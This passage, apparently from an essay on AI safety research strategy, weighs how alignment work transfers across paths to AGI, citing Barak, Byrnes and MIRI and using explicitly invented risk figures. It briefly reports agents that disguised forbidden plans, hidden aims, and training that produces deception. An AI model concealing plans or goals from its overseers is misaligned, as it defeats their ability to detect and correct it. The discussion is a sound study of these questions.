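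Work on specifying aims carries over from oracles to agents, because designers of both have to define what counts as a good result. It matters less for emulations, which get their values from the scanned brain. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues for specifying aims in detailed rules rather than a few principles, much as a country relies on hundreds of thousands of pages of law. In cases the rules don't cover, the AI would do what ordinary people consider reasonable. Such a specification could govern both an oracle's answers and an agent's actions, though Barak acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make AI follow one reliably.

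Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, could help find hidden aims in an oracle, an agent or a successor that an agent has designed. Barak thinks people expect too much of it. He suspects that the processes inside AI systems are messy, so any description simple enough to understand will sometimes be wrong, and safety may require a description that holds 99.999 percent of the time. He still considers interpretability useful for diagnosis, such as checking which of two training methods produces more deception. His doubts are a good reason not to rely on interpretability alone, but a diagnostic tool that works on several paths to AGI is still worth having.

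Other research applies to a single path. Hiding an oracle's answers at random, as in the counterfactual oracle, doesn't help align an emulation. Proofs that an AI can trust its successor matter only if AIs design their successors. Studies of how synapses change over months are mainly useful for emulation.

The invented numbers suggest that whether research carries over between paths matters less than it seems. A project that removes 2 percent of the risk on every path lowers total risk by about 0.40 percentage points. One that removes 2 percent of the risk from agents only lowers it by 0.38, because nearly all the risk comes from agents. Removing 10 percent of the oracle's own risk lowers the total by only 0.13. It therefore matters more that research on today's systems still works on the agents people eventually build than that it applies to every path.

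### Do present systems teach us about AGI?

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, an essay from December 2023, argues that the worry about AGI comes from thinking about humans, who can make secret plans and become much better at it as they become more intelligent. The essay accepts the evidence that language models don't plot like this, but takes it as a sign that they aren't on the way to AGI. It says that studying them to learn about AGI would be like studying gorillas' brains to learn how to win a philosophical debate with a human.

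On this view, the limits that make language models safe also keep them from doing anything as impressive as inventing a new science, and developers are working hard to remove those limits. A small design change might one day remove them. The developers would still believe their systems were safe, because all their evidence would come from the old design.

That last point is a good warning, whatever one thinks of the rest. But a commenter objected that AI no cleverer than people could still transform the world by doing all human research faster and more cheaply. Such an AI might also need to write down any complicated plan, which would let people read it. The commenter put the chance of this at about 15 percent, and another commenter thought it much more likely. The first commenter also thought that carefully designed experiments on current models could produce significant evidence, even if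 the ordinary good behaviour of chatbots doesn't. The essay's author conceded that the title might not be the most accurate, but mostly stood by the argument.

Events since then have weakened it. Systems built on language models now do a good deal of AI research, and a few of the agents that Chen and colleagues tested disguised forbidden plans. Even such clumsy cheating makes it hard to treat current systems as entirely different from the ones people worry about.

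Barak, by contrast, expects AGI to be, to a significant extent, a scaled-up version of current models, so researchers can develop and test safety methods on the models they have. For the same reason, he is sceptical of any method that shows no sign of working today. Safety research reduces risk only if people adopt it, and Barak thinks they have to start early because adoption is slow. For example, researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a method for checking whether data has been altered, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems were still using it in 2020.

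A survey for a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, and The Decoder reports that 76 percent thought it unlikely. According to van der Weij, the survey had 475 respondents, 67 percent of them academics and 19 percent from companies. Those who doubted scaling may still consider current systems informative. An AGI could need several new ideas and still have a language model at its core, so some of what researchers learn from today's models would still apply.

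Even a pessimist about scaling has reason to support research on present systems. Suppose this research would remove 40 percent of the risk from agents if AGI resembles present systems, and only 5 percent if it doesn't. With a 60 percent chance of resemblance, the expected reduction in risk is 26 percent. With a 24 percent chance, the most pessimistic reading of the survey, it is still about 13 percent.

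### Planning for a design nobody has built

Byrnes, who once defended stopping at oracles, works on the case where language models don't lead to AGI. He expects researchers to find out how the human cortex learns and build AGI on similar principles, making it a kind of neuromorphic AI. He doesn't rule out language models, but says many alignment researchers see at least a 10 percent chance that people will invent AGI without language models. He thinks that chance is high enough to justify planning for it.

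Byrnes wants people to work out how to give such a system decent motives before they work out exactly how it learns. Learning doesn't supply motives by itself. If the game-playing program MuZero received a reward of zero whatever it did, it would act at random forever and never try to be helpful. In people, Byrnes says, drives such as hunger and the desire for company come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem. Understanding the cortex would therefore help people make an AGI more capable, but it wouldn't show them how to make it kind.

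The AI researcher Dileep George has suggested that people will notice problems and adapt as AGI gradually develops. Byrnes replies that people have left plenty of obvious, severe problems unsolved. He adds that owners might keep running an AGI that secretly cared nothing about human welfare if it made them money. He thinks enough is already known about AGI's design to start alignment research, since an AGI would probably learn a model of the world and use it to plan for rewards.

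Byrnes's argument depends on that outline being right. MIRI's early work on proofs, which developers have so far not needed, shows the danger of planning too far ahead. Byrnes has the advantage of a working example, the brain, that researchers can study now. But language models might become just good enough to invent a better design themselves, and that design needn't resemble the brain.

An unlikely path can still matter if its risk is high. Suppose neuromorphic AI has a 10 percent chance of coming first and a risk of 35 percent without research, and research could remove a fifth of that risk. Multiplying these numbers, which are also invented, gives 0.007. That is more than the oracle's 0.005, even though the oracle is more than twice as likely to come first.

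### When research is relevant but may not work

MIRI had worked on alignment for longer than almost anyone, but said early in 2024 that policy and communications would probably be higher priorities for it than research. In 2020 it had concluded that a major research effort begun in 2017 had largely failed. An autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI. MIRI thought the field was very unlikely to make enough progress in time to prevent human extinction, so its main goal became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

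MIRI thought alignment was as relevant as before, but that the risk was enormous and research could remove very little of it. If the risk from agents is 90 percent and research can remove only 1 percent of that, then with 94 percent of worlds reaching agents, research lowers the overall risk by about 0.8 percentage points. A campaign with a 5 percent chance of an effective halt would lower it by about 4.2 points, five times as much. If instead the risk is 20 percent and research can remove 40 percent of it, as assumed earlier, research is worth 7.5 points and the same campaign only 0.9. MIRI's choice therefore makes sense only if research is much less effective than the optimists believe.

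Nobody has measured how effective alignment research is. Chen and colleagues' results are some evidence that it can do more than MIRI thought. But MIRI thought most existing research didn't address the main difficulties of aligning systems smarter than people, and experiments on small models can't show whether MIRI was right.

Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the change. One member of staff thought research was still what the organisation did best, and wanted it to concentrate on technical work that could support safety standards. An outside critic feared MIRI would have little political influence but would discourage people from doing research. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares thought humanity shouldn't attempt alignment at its present level of ability, and should first make people more intelligent, perhaps through brain emulation.

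That plan also needs a halt, which would make ordinary alignment research more valuable. If ten extra years let research remove 20 percent of the risk instead of 1 percent, the same research would be worth twenty times as much.
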